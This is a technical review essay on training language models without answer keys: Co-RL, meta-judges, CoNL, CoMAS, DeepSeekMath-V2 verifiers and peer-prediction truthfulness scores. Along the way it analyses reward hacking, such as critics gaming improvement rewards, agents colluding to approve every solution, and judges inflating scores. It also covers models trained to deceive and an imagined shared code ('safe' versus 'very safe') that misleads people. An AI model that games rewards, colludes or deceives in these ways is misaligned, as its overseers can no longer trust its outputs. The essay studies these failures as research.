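Yang and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen and Llama models on the harder levels of the MATH dataset, giving one member of each pair rephrased questions. They tested each model on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and science. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Co-RL | Training with an answer key |
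|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL scores 3.0 to 7.9 points higher than the untrained models and 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best competing method without labels. Surprisingly, it also beats training with true answers, but I would give that result little weight because, for Qwen2.5-7B, the whole lead comes from GPQA, and training with true answers scores higher on the average of the other six tests.

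The table understates the difference in stability. By the end of training, the TTRL versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were about 22 points behind their Co-RL counterparts on MATH-500. Qwen had collapsed and Llama had declined steadily. Qwen's gap on that test is 2 points in the main comparison, so the TTRL score there presumably comes from before the collapse, but a developer without labels would not know when to stop training.

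Co-RL trains two models, which takes twice as much compute as training one. To account for this, Yang and colleagues also trained the two models in a pair separately with TTRL and had them vote together at test time. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

On four benchmarks of math questions with images, Co-RL improved vision-language models by 1.6 to 4.4 points and beat TTRL in six of eight comparisons. In a comparison with CoMAS, a method in which agents discuss answers and a model scores the discussion, Co-RL averaged 63.0% and CoMAS averaged 58.9%. Most of that lead came from MATH-500 and two programming tests, while CoMAS was slightly ahead on SciBench, a set of college science problems.

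Several kinds of variety seem to help:

- **Model family.** At the end of training, two separately trained copies of the same model gave the same majority answer on 79.8% of problems. For models from different families the figure was 68.4%.
- **Wording.** Giving one model rephrased questions lowered agreement further, to 60.4%. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did the rephrasing, so this version had some outside help.
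- **Size.** Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B improved together, from 42.1% to 47.8% and from 50.4% to 57.4%. When the smaller model only taught and did not learn, the larger one reached 55.8%.

Across twelve runs, those with lower agreement tended to have larger gains over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88. The total effect is modest, though, as the four text models averaged 47.9% accuracy with TTRL and 49.8% with all the sources of variety except size.

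### Why shared errors are the weak point

Co-RL can correct a model only where its peer does better, so separate weights don't help if the models hold the same misconceptions. In the example of the two complementary models, each was strong where the other was weak. Suppose instead that both were right 90% of the time on the same half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. Their chances would add up to 1.8 on the first half and 0.4 on the second, and both models would end at 50%, as each would have alone.

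Before any training, Yang and colleagues compared models on 500 MATH problems. In pairs from different families, exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of the problems, compared with 19% to 25% for pairs from the same family. Two models gave the same wrong answer on no more than about 5% of the problems. This favours Co-RL, because a wrong label from one model does harm only if the other model sometimes gives that answer too.

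Models' errors overlap much more on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, models will be able to learn less from each other as they improve, which is when labels are expected to become scarce.

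More recent measurements also find shared errors:

- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, against 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

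A large majority is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. Ding drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1. On GPQA questions where at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, which is a problem for methods that give consistent models more votes.

Choosing partners that seem different may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They scored shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose open-ended writing differed most in meaning scored 0.139, and pairs whose writing differed least scored 0.141, so difference in meaning predicted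 almost nothing about how often models shared wrong answers.

A measure based on file compression did better. Two texts with common patterns compress well together, so poor joint compression suggests that different processes produced them. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Even those pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. The measure can compare candidate partners without an answer key, but the study is correlational, and nobody has yet shown that choosing partners this way improves training.

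### Answers that cannot be matched

Voting works only if a program can check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers or multiple-choice letters, but two essays almost never match word for word. If Co-RL treated whole essays as answers, each essay would get one vote. Each model's label would then be an arbitrary essay from its peer, and none of the model's own essays would match it, so every reward would be 0 and neither model would learn.

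One way round this is to group answers by meaning. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes EMPO, a method that does this and rewards each answer according to the size of its group. This suits factual questions that can be answered in different words. It suits plans and stories less well, because two good plans may have little in common, and the most common idea for a story is likely to be the most conventional.

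Voting on the conclusion can't check whether a proof is valid. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same statement, so the vote would be unanimous whether or not the steps were valid.

A developer could still train on questions with short answers and hope that the gains carry over. Co-RL's models improved at programming after training only on mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 21.1% to 26.2% on LiveCodeBench. But Yang and colleagues only used benchmarks whose answers can be checked, and did not measure whether the models became better at writing essays, plans or proofs.

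## Rewarding critiques that help another agent improve

When a program can't compare two essays or proofs, a judge has to read them, and training works only as well as the judge does. A developer could train the judge too, but that requires a way to tell whether its verdicts are right, which a non-verifiable task lacks. One proposal is to check whether the generator's next draft improves after a critic points out a flaw. If it does, the criticism was probably sound.

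### Judging the judge

In self-rewarding training, the judge gets better or worse as a side effect. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own scores. It agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of answer pairs at first and 81.7% two rounds later, while its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. They acknowledge that length may account for part of the model's rising win rate, since judges tend to favour long answers.

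*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has Llama-3-8B-Instruct write answers and judge them, and adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which the model compares its own judgments. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each one 11 times. The average scores determine which answers it is trained to prefer when writing. To train its judging, the method takes the answer whose scores vary most, has the meta-judge compare pairs of judgments of that answer, and trains the model to prefer the winning judgments. Among answers with similarly high scores, the method uses the shortest as the good example, which limits answer length.

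After four rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its answers still averaged about 2,000 characters. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about four points. The first 2.5 points of the gain came from initial training on human rankings.

The meta-judge soon developed its own bias toward higher scores. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. The judge learned to give high marks, and its average score for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Judge training stopped after two of the four rounds. Adding a fourth role to judge the meta-judge would presumably lead to the same problem.

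### How CoNL rewards a critic

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, try to avoid this regress by rewarding a critic for the effect of its critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) had already used the quality of revised answers to reward critiques, but it trained only the critic. Sui and Hooi's method, CoNL, trains a single policy to write, criticise and rank. The policy plays several agents, usually four, with different personas in their prompts, such as a rigorous formalist or an adversarial skeptic. A conversation has four rounds:

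1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads all the answers, compares them in pairs, and criticises whichever ones it chooses. This is a *blind ranking*, because no agent sees how the others ranked the answers.
3. Each agent reads the critiques of its own answer, along with everyone's original answers, and then revises or defends its answer.
4. Each agent compares the revised answers in pairs.

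The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores, gives each answer a score $V$ such that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a} + e^{V_b}}$$

The method looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. It does this once for the first ranking and once for the last, which gives $V^{\text{init}}$ and $V^{\text{final}}$. Agent $i$ can then earn three rewards:

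- The *solution reward* is the final score of its own answer, $V_i^{\text{final}}$.
- The *diagnostic reward* is the sum of the gains made by the agents it criticised, $\sum_k \max(0, V_k^{\text{final}} - V_k^{\text{init}})$.
- The *majority reward* is the share of its final comparisons that agree with the majority of agents.

The weights are 1, 2 and 1. Each reward applies only to the text it was given for, so the diagnostic reward trains the critiques and the majority reward trains the final ranking. The first ranking gets no reward, because otherwise an agent could learn to rank a rival's answer too low, criticise it, and be rewarded when the score recovered.

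In one of the paper's examples, an answer to a competition problem starts with a score of 0.43. Another agent criticises it, the author revises it, and the score rises to 0.71. The critic's diagnostic reward is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28, which becomes 0.56 after applying the paper's stated weight of 2. (The paper's own calculation uses 5 instead and gets 1.40.) A second critic of the same answer would also have received 0.56, even if its comments were useless. If the score had fallen, the diagnostic reward would have been zero, with no penalty.

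### Two examples with wrong answers

Sui and Hooi present this example as a successful diagnosis, but the mathematics is wrong. The problem asks for the maximum of $x^2 + y^2$ when $\log_2(2x+y) = \log_4(4xy)$. The logarithms are defined only if $x$ and $y$ are both positive. The condition means that $(2x+y)^2 = 4xy$, which simplifies to $4x^2 + y^2 = 0$, and no positive numbers satisfy that. The problem as printed therefore has no solution, and the supposedly correct answer of 5 is wrong. The critic derived $4x^2 + y^2 = 0$ but dismissed it as a mistake.

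A second example goes wrong in the opposite direction. A bug walks at random along the edges of a cube, and the question is how likely it is to be at its starting corner after exactly seven moves. A return always takes an even number of moves, so the probability is zero. One agent answers 91/729. Another correctly suspects an error in its transition probabilities, but the first agent defends them. The answer's score barely changes, from 0.82 to 0.80, so the critic earns nothing. The paper gives 91/729 as the correct answer and calls the critique a false alarm.

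A few examples can't establish how often this happens in training, but they illustrate a weakness of the diagnostic reward. When no agent in the group has the right answer, the critic earns its reward by persuading the group.

### Results and ablations

The table shows CoNL's accuracy in percent with Qwen3-8B. The method in the third row is the closest comparison because it uses the same four-round conversation, but it rewards agents for agreeing with the majority answer.

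| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no training | 60.0 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| Four-agent debate, no training | 64.5 | 64.2 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Conversation with majority-answer reward | 69.8 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| CoNL | 76.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 87.1 |

CoNL also led on most tests with three other models, usually by less. The AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a lead of 6.7 points there is two problems. The gap between the first and last rows overstates the effect of training, because CoNL's figure is the accuracy of the top-ranked answer after a conversation between four agents. A fairer baseline would be the untrained model using the same conversation process.

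Sui and Hooi also removed parts of the method one at a time. The next table shows the rank correlation, which measures how well the final scores separate correct from incorrect answers on DeepMath. A correlation of 0 is no better than random.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.1 | 0.78 |
| Without majority reward | 85.2 | 0.68 |
| Without solution reward | 84.8 | 0.70 |
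| Without diagnostic reward | 83.5 | 0.55 |
| Without blind ranking | 82.5 | 0.45 |

Removing blind ranking hurt results the most, including on AIME 2025, where the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.39. The paper uses this result to justify both hiding the rankings and leaving the first ranking unrewarded, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Still, an honest starting score seems to matter more than any single reward. The number of agents matters less. Accuracy on DeepMath was 84.5% with two agents and 87.4% with eight.

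Critiques appear to correct many more answers than they make wrong. On DeepMath, 82.4% of initially wrong answers became right, while 3.1% of initially right answers became wrong. On AIME 2025, the rates were 41.2% and 9.4%.

The DeepMath rates are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If 70.5% of first answers were correct, as for the untrained model, these rates would raise the share of correct answers to about 93%, well above the reported 87.1%. The rates may cover only some of the conversations.

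The critiques may not account for all the repairs either. An author sees the other agents' answers before revising, so it can copy a better one, or it may notice its own mistake when rereading its answer. Sui and Hooi did not test a version in which agents revise without critiques.

### What the benchmarks leave open

CoNL is meant for tasks such as creative writing and ethical reasoning, but all of its benchmarks have answer keys. The keys make it possible to measure accuracy, and CoNL never used them to compute rewards. But as with Co-RL, the results don't show whether the gains carry over to tasks without answer keys. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey of training in which models play against or with themselves, found that most studies in this field concentrate on verifiable tasks.

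As in TTRL, the training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, so the scores don't measure how well the model would do on new problems.

### How a critic can earn without helping

Bradley–Terry scores are relative. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't measure whether the group as a whole has improved. If all four answers got better by the same amount, their relative scores would stay the same and no critic would earn a reward. If one answer got worse, the others' relative scores would rise and their critics would be rewarded. In the paper's third example, all four scores go up, but comparisons among the four answers alone can't justify that.

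Random changes in the ranking can also reward critics. Suppose three answers score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the agents reverse the order in the final ranking although no answer has really changed. The third answer gains 0.4, so anyone who criticised it earns 0.8 after weighting, while critics of the first answer lose nothing even though its score falls by 0.4. If scores fluctuate randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, criticising one more answer adds about 0.04 to a critic's reward on average, before weighting, so a critic does best by criticising everyone.

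If only one agent notices a flaw in a polished answer, it loses part of the majority reward by ranking the answer honestly. It would earn more by predicting what the others will prefer. Since all the agents share the same weights, they are likely to share misconceptions too, and giving them different personas may do little to prevent this.

Sui and Hooi expect authors to defend correct answers against bad critiques, but models that haven't been trained to do this often fail. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer questions, read one another's reasoning, and answer again over two rounds. They compared the majority vote before and after discussion for ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Discussion lowered accuracy for all ten groups on a test of common sense and for seven on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,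 where one group fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On grade-school mathematics, six of the ten improved. Many models gave up correct answers to agree with the others.

Those models had no incentive to resist bad arguments, and training might provide one. But rewarding improvement alone may be a poor way to train a critic, even when an answer key confirms the improvement. *Critique-RL* (2025) tested several rewards computed by checking the generator's original and revised answers against an answer key. None taught the critic to reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Some critics became too cautious and encouraged the generator to keep its answers, while others pushed for too many changes.

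### Turning a discussion into rewards

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, reward the critic for finding faults, whether or not anyone fixes them. One agent proposes a solution, another lists its mistakes, and a third reads both and gives a score $\tau$ of 1, 2 or 3. A score of 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism is wrong, and a score of 1 means that the criticism has found a fatal error. The rewards are

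$$r_{\text{solution}} = \frac{\tau - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critique}} = 1 - r_{\text{solution}}$$

The generator and the critic therefore compete for a fixed total of 1. The scoring agent gets a reward of 0 for a valid score and −1 for one that a program can't read, so its reward gives it no direct incentive to favour either side or to be accurate. The method picks agents for each role at random, so every agent trains in all three.

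Four copies of Qwen2.5-3B were trained this way on 2,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. Working alone, the trained model improved by 0.7 to 2.2 points on seven benchmarks. The largest gain, 19.8 points, came on grade-school mathematics when the agents worked together in a conversation framework called AutoGen. But untrained agents scored only 52.6% in that set-up, compared with 84.0% for a single agent. Training raised the group's score to 72.4%, undoing part of the harm the conversation had caused. A version trained with just one agent gained slightly more in the same set-up, 20.8 points.

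The competition seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues removed the critiques and let agents score solutions directly, the agents became increasingly strict. When the researchers removed the scoring step and rewarded critics for agreeing with one another, the agents learned to approve every solution, a simple case of collusion. Both versions ended up worse than the untrained model.

Xue and colleagues also compared the rewards with an answer key. At the start of training, 39.5% of the solutions that the rewards marked as correct were correct, and this rose to 50.1%. The agents' overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 45.8% over the same period, so a solution marked as correct was only slightly more likely to be correct than the average solution. Such a weak signal would be expected to produce only small improvements.

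One of the paper's sample conversations is about the length of a copper wire. The solution uses a radius that is off by a factor of ten and gets 49.14 cm, when the true length is about 5,000 cm. The critic spots the wrong radius but claims that the corrected calculation also gives 49.14 cm. The scoring agent gives the solution a 1, citing an incorrect value of π that no agent had used. The critic earns the full reward, so training reinforces its false claims along with the correct one.

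### Critics for essays and research reports

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026), Kim, Khalifa and colleagues tested this approach on real non-verifiable tasks, namely creative writing and long research reports. They used Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic. A much larger frozen judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the first draft, the critique and the revision, then gives a mark from 1 to 10 for whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the generator acts on it, and whether that aspect of the text improves. The critic trains on these marks. The generator then learns to prefer its improved drafts to its first ones. The critic and generator take turns training for three rounds.

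On WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored by a model, the generator improved from 72.3 to 76.7. It reached 76.0 with a critic trained only once, at the start, and 75.6 with a critic rewarded only for a better revision, which is close to CoNL's idea. With the untrained 120-billion-parameter model as critic, it still reached 75.4, so most of the gain came from training on revisions rather than from training the critic.

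Kim and colleagues also ran the control that CoNL lacks. Before the generator had any training, they had it revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 |
| The trained critic's comments on this text | 2.78 |

The right critique clearly helps, but about a third of the improvement would have come from a second attempt anyway. A reward based on improvement alone credits the critic with that third as well.

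Three students compared outputs for 50 writing prompts without knowing which model had produced them. On 36 prompts they preferred the version in which the critic and generator were trained in turns, and on 5 they preferred the version whose critic was trained only once. The sample is small, but it suggests that the extra training improved the writing by human judgment as well as by the models'. The larger judge model set the standard of quality throughout, so a group of models of similar ability might not get the same result.

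### Training a proof verifier and checking its work

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof received 1, one with minor errors or missing details received 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw received 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score. Its reward was one minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's.

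A verifier can still earn this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's reports as well, and trained a *meta-verifier* on these ratings to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They then set the verifier's reward to the product of its format, accuracy and meta-verification scores, so a report with invented errors earns little even if it gives the proof the right score.

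The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier was trained to score well with, so some of the rise may reflect higher ratings without better reports.

The generator has to write a proof and then assess it. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to do both tends to declare its proof correct even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws. The new reward is

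$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{self}})$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the generator's own score matches the verifier's and its self-assessment holds up under meta-verification. A fatally flawed proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 0.24, while the same proof presented as perfect gets 0. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. This rewards the generator for finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

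As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority of its checks must confirm the problem.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

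This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' labels in spot checks. But the verifier and the generator come from the same model, so they may miss the same flaws. If every analysis misses a flaw, the faulty proof enters the training data labelled as perfect.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results are much stronger evidence than scores from the model's own verifier. The model used a lot of computation at test time. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each of them 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

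## Rewarding answers that help predict other agents' answers

*Peer prediction* rewards an agent when its answer helps to predict other agents' answers, so no critic or verifier has to decide whether the answer is good. The idea comes from mechanism design, the study in economics of rules under which self-interested people do best by behaving as the designer wants.

### Why rewarding agreement invites lying

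*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) studies how to get honest reviews of things like films and restaurants, whose quality nobody can verify. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another fails because it can reward dishonest reviews. In a simple example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product gives 85% of its users a good experience, and a bad product gives 45% of its users a good experience. A reviewer who has a bad experience should think the product is probably bad, but the next reviewer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A reviewer paid for agreement would therefore report a good experience after having a bad one.

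Their alternative treats each report as a forecast. If a reviewer reports a bad experience, the organiser calculates a 54% chance that the next reviewer will report a good one. After a report of a good experience, the chance is 71%. The organiser then pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next reviewer's actual report. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people maximise their expected payment by revealing what they really believe. After a bad experience, the truth earns −0.69 on average and a false report earns −0.75. (Adding a constant makes the payments positive.)

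Honesty is a reviewer's best strategy here only if the other reviewers are honest. If everyone reports a good experience whatever happened, each reviewer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, whereas honest reviewers average −0.63. No reviewer can gain by being the only one to report differently. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) mentions an online experiment in which people coordinated in this way. The scheme also requires the organiser to know all the probabilities in advance.

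Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removed that requirement by also asking people to predict how others would answer. Roughly, an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. The method's guarantee needs an unlimited number of similar respondents. Schoenebeck and Yu's method needs only three agents. A *source* and a *target* each answer the question, and an *expert* predicts the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source's reward increases with how much its answer improves the prediction.

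### The score for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, gave these three roles to language models. Several participants answer a question, and a separate expert model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely one participant's answer is with and without another's. A source $s$ earns the following score from a target $t$:

$$\text{score}(s, t) = \log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

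Here $A_s$ and $A_t$ are their answers, and the probabilities come from the expert. A participant's total score is the sum of its scores over all targets and experts. The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with the answers of two students called Alice and Bob, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. A program then reads off the probability that the expert gives to Bob's actual answer, so the expert doesn't need to write anything. A second prompt leaves Alice out.

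Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, X and Y, and any two participants privately agree 80% of the time. If the source says X, the expert raises its probability that the target will say X from 50% to 80%. The source then earns log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, if the target says X, and log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, if it says Y. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits.

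A source that always answers X gives the expert no information. If the expert accounts for this, its estimate stays at 50% and the score is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. The next table gives the expected score in bits for three kinds of source when the target is honest.

| What the source reports | Expert assumes honesty | Expert knows the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Its private answer | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Always X | −0.32 | 0 |
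| The opposite of its private answer | −0.92 | 0.28 |

Lying reduces a source's reward if the expert believes its answers. But if the expert knows that the source consistently lies, the source gets the same reward as an honest one, because the expert can reverse its answers.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts hold the same correct beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. Honesty by every agent is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its expected reward by changing only its own behaviour. Misreporting makes the expert's forecast worse, and the reward the participant expects to lose is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

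Under the same theorem, no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. In equilibrium, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its report and the target's. By the data-processing inequality, distorting the reports can't increase this mutual information, though some distortions leave it unchanged.

The proof of this second part covers only the participants. An expert earns log Pr(A_t | A_s) + log Pr(A_t), which rewards accurate forecasts but is highest when the target is completely predictable. In the two-answer example, the expert averages −1.72 bits per forecast pair if everyone is honest and 0 if every participant always says X. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid this problem by subtracting three times the first forecast's score from the source's payment, so that the total payment depends only on mutual information. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three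 to get more stable evaluation scores. This does no harm while the expert is frozen, as in their experiments, but the problem could return if one model learned to play all three roles.

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. The second theorem therefore lets priors differ, as long as those of the participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. It also assumes limits on how strongly one answer can bear on another ($I_0$) and on how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can diverge ($L_0$). With probability $1 - \delta$, an agent can then gain at most $\epsilon$ by lying alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

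$$16B \log\left(B + \frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible answers and $B$ is the sum of $I_0$ and $L_0$ divided by $\epsilon$. Qiu and colleagues summarise this as needing a large and diverse pool. Suppose $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A question with four options then needs about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it needs about 1.6 million of each. The experiments used a handful of models, so any success they had is evidence for the method but does not follow from this theorem.

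### Restoring honesty after deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine, and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They used answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Three answered normally, and the fourth had instructions to answer every question deceptively. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters.

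They first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a judge model worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times as large as the expert.

This is a striking result for such a weak expert, but the test was fairly easy in three ways:

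- Three of the four participants were honest, so an answer that resembled most of the others was usually an honest one.
- The model only had to recover an ability that it had before the deceptive training. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it may not teach much that is new.
- The researchers scored the pairs before training began. The model therefore had no chance to try out new kinds of answer and discover which ones fooled the expert, as it could in reinforcement learning.

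### Weak experts and strong liars

Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones better as the participants became larger relative to the expert. They tested experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on participants with 2 to 27 billion, and the result held when participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. Judge models usually become less reliable as the models they judge get stronger, and they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

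They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage. The gap between an honest source's score and a deceptive one's therefore widens as the expert gets weaker. This must have a limit, because an expert that couldn't follow the testimony at all would learn nothing from it.

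The trend is uneven. The next table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy. Chance is 50%.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |

The smallest experts did best, but the 3-billion-parameter expert favoured the liar in slightly more than half of cases. A developer would have to test candidate experts on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

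In most of these tests, the deceptive models had been prompted to deceive. The same trend appeared with MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also appeared when the participants came from different model families and when half of them were deceptive, so similarity to an honest majority can't be the whole explanation.

A method that detects lies does not necessarily detect mistakes. In a separate test, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and answer correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, higher than any peer-prediction expert. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label tend to be low. If a developer has a judge that can follow the answers, the judge is probably a better guide to correctness.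 Peer prediction is more promising when every available judge is much weaker than the model.

How well the score tracks accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for non-verifiable tasks, because the score worked best in subjects where answers are relatively easy to check. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less on scientific subjects, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorems' assumptions.

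### What else can earn a high score

Honesty shares the highest payoff with some dishonest strategies. If every participant always reports the opposite of what it believes and the expert knows this, they all earn the same 0.28 bits as honest participants. Schoenebeck and Yu call this a *permutation equilibrium*, because the agents have only relabelled their answers. No mechanism that lacks prior knowledge of the agents can reward honesty strictly more than these relabellings. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) offers partial reassurance. In the mechanism it studies, if all agents use the same strategy in equilibrium and earn nearly as much as honest agents, that strategy must be close to honesty or to a relabelling of it.

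Language models are unlikely to swap "yes" and "no" in every answer, since a frozen expert that reads ordinary English would penalise it. A milder distortion is more plausible, such as every model calling risky plans "safe" and safe plans "very safe". An expert that had seen enough examples could still tell the two kinds of plan apart, so the models' rewards would not fall, but a person who trusted their words would be misled. An expert trained alongside the models could learn such a code more easily.

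A capable model may also know what the others are likely to get wrong. In slides on their method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. It turns four times, though the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to guess that others will say four. The intuition behind the method is that knowledge helps with prediction.

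But the same knowledge can make it rewarding to give the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is four, but nine in ten of the other participants say three and the rest say four. A weak expert considers both answers equally likely and expects any two participants to agree 80% of the time. A source that says three then scores 0.48 bits on average, and one that says four scores −1.12. So even a source that knows the correct answer does best by repeating the common mistake. An expert that knew how common the mistake was would not be misled, but the method is meant for experts that know less than the participants.

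The theorems don't cover this case because they treat each participant's information as a single private answer. Miller and colleagues had already described the problem that arises when reviewers have their own opinion and also know what the next reviewer will think. They compare such reviewers to "yes men", who tell the boss what the boss already believes. They suggest asking separately about everything that might help predict the next report, which is hard to do with a model because nobody can list all the information it has.

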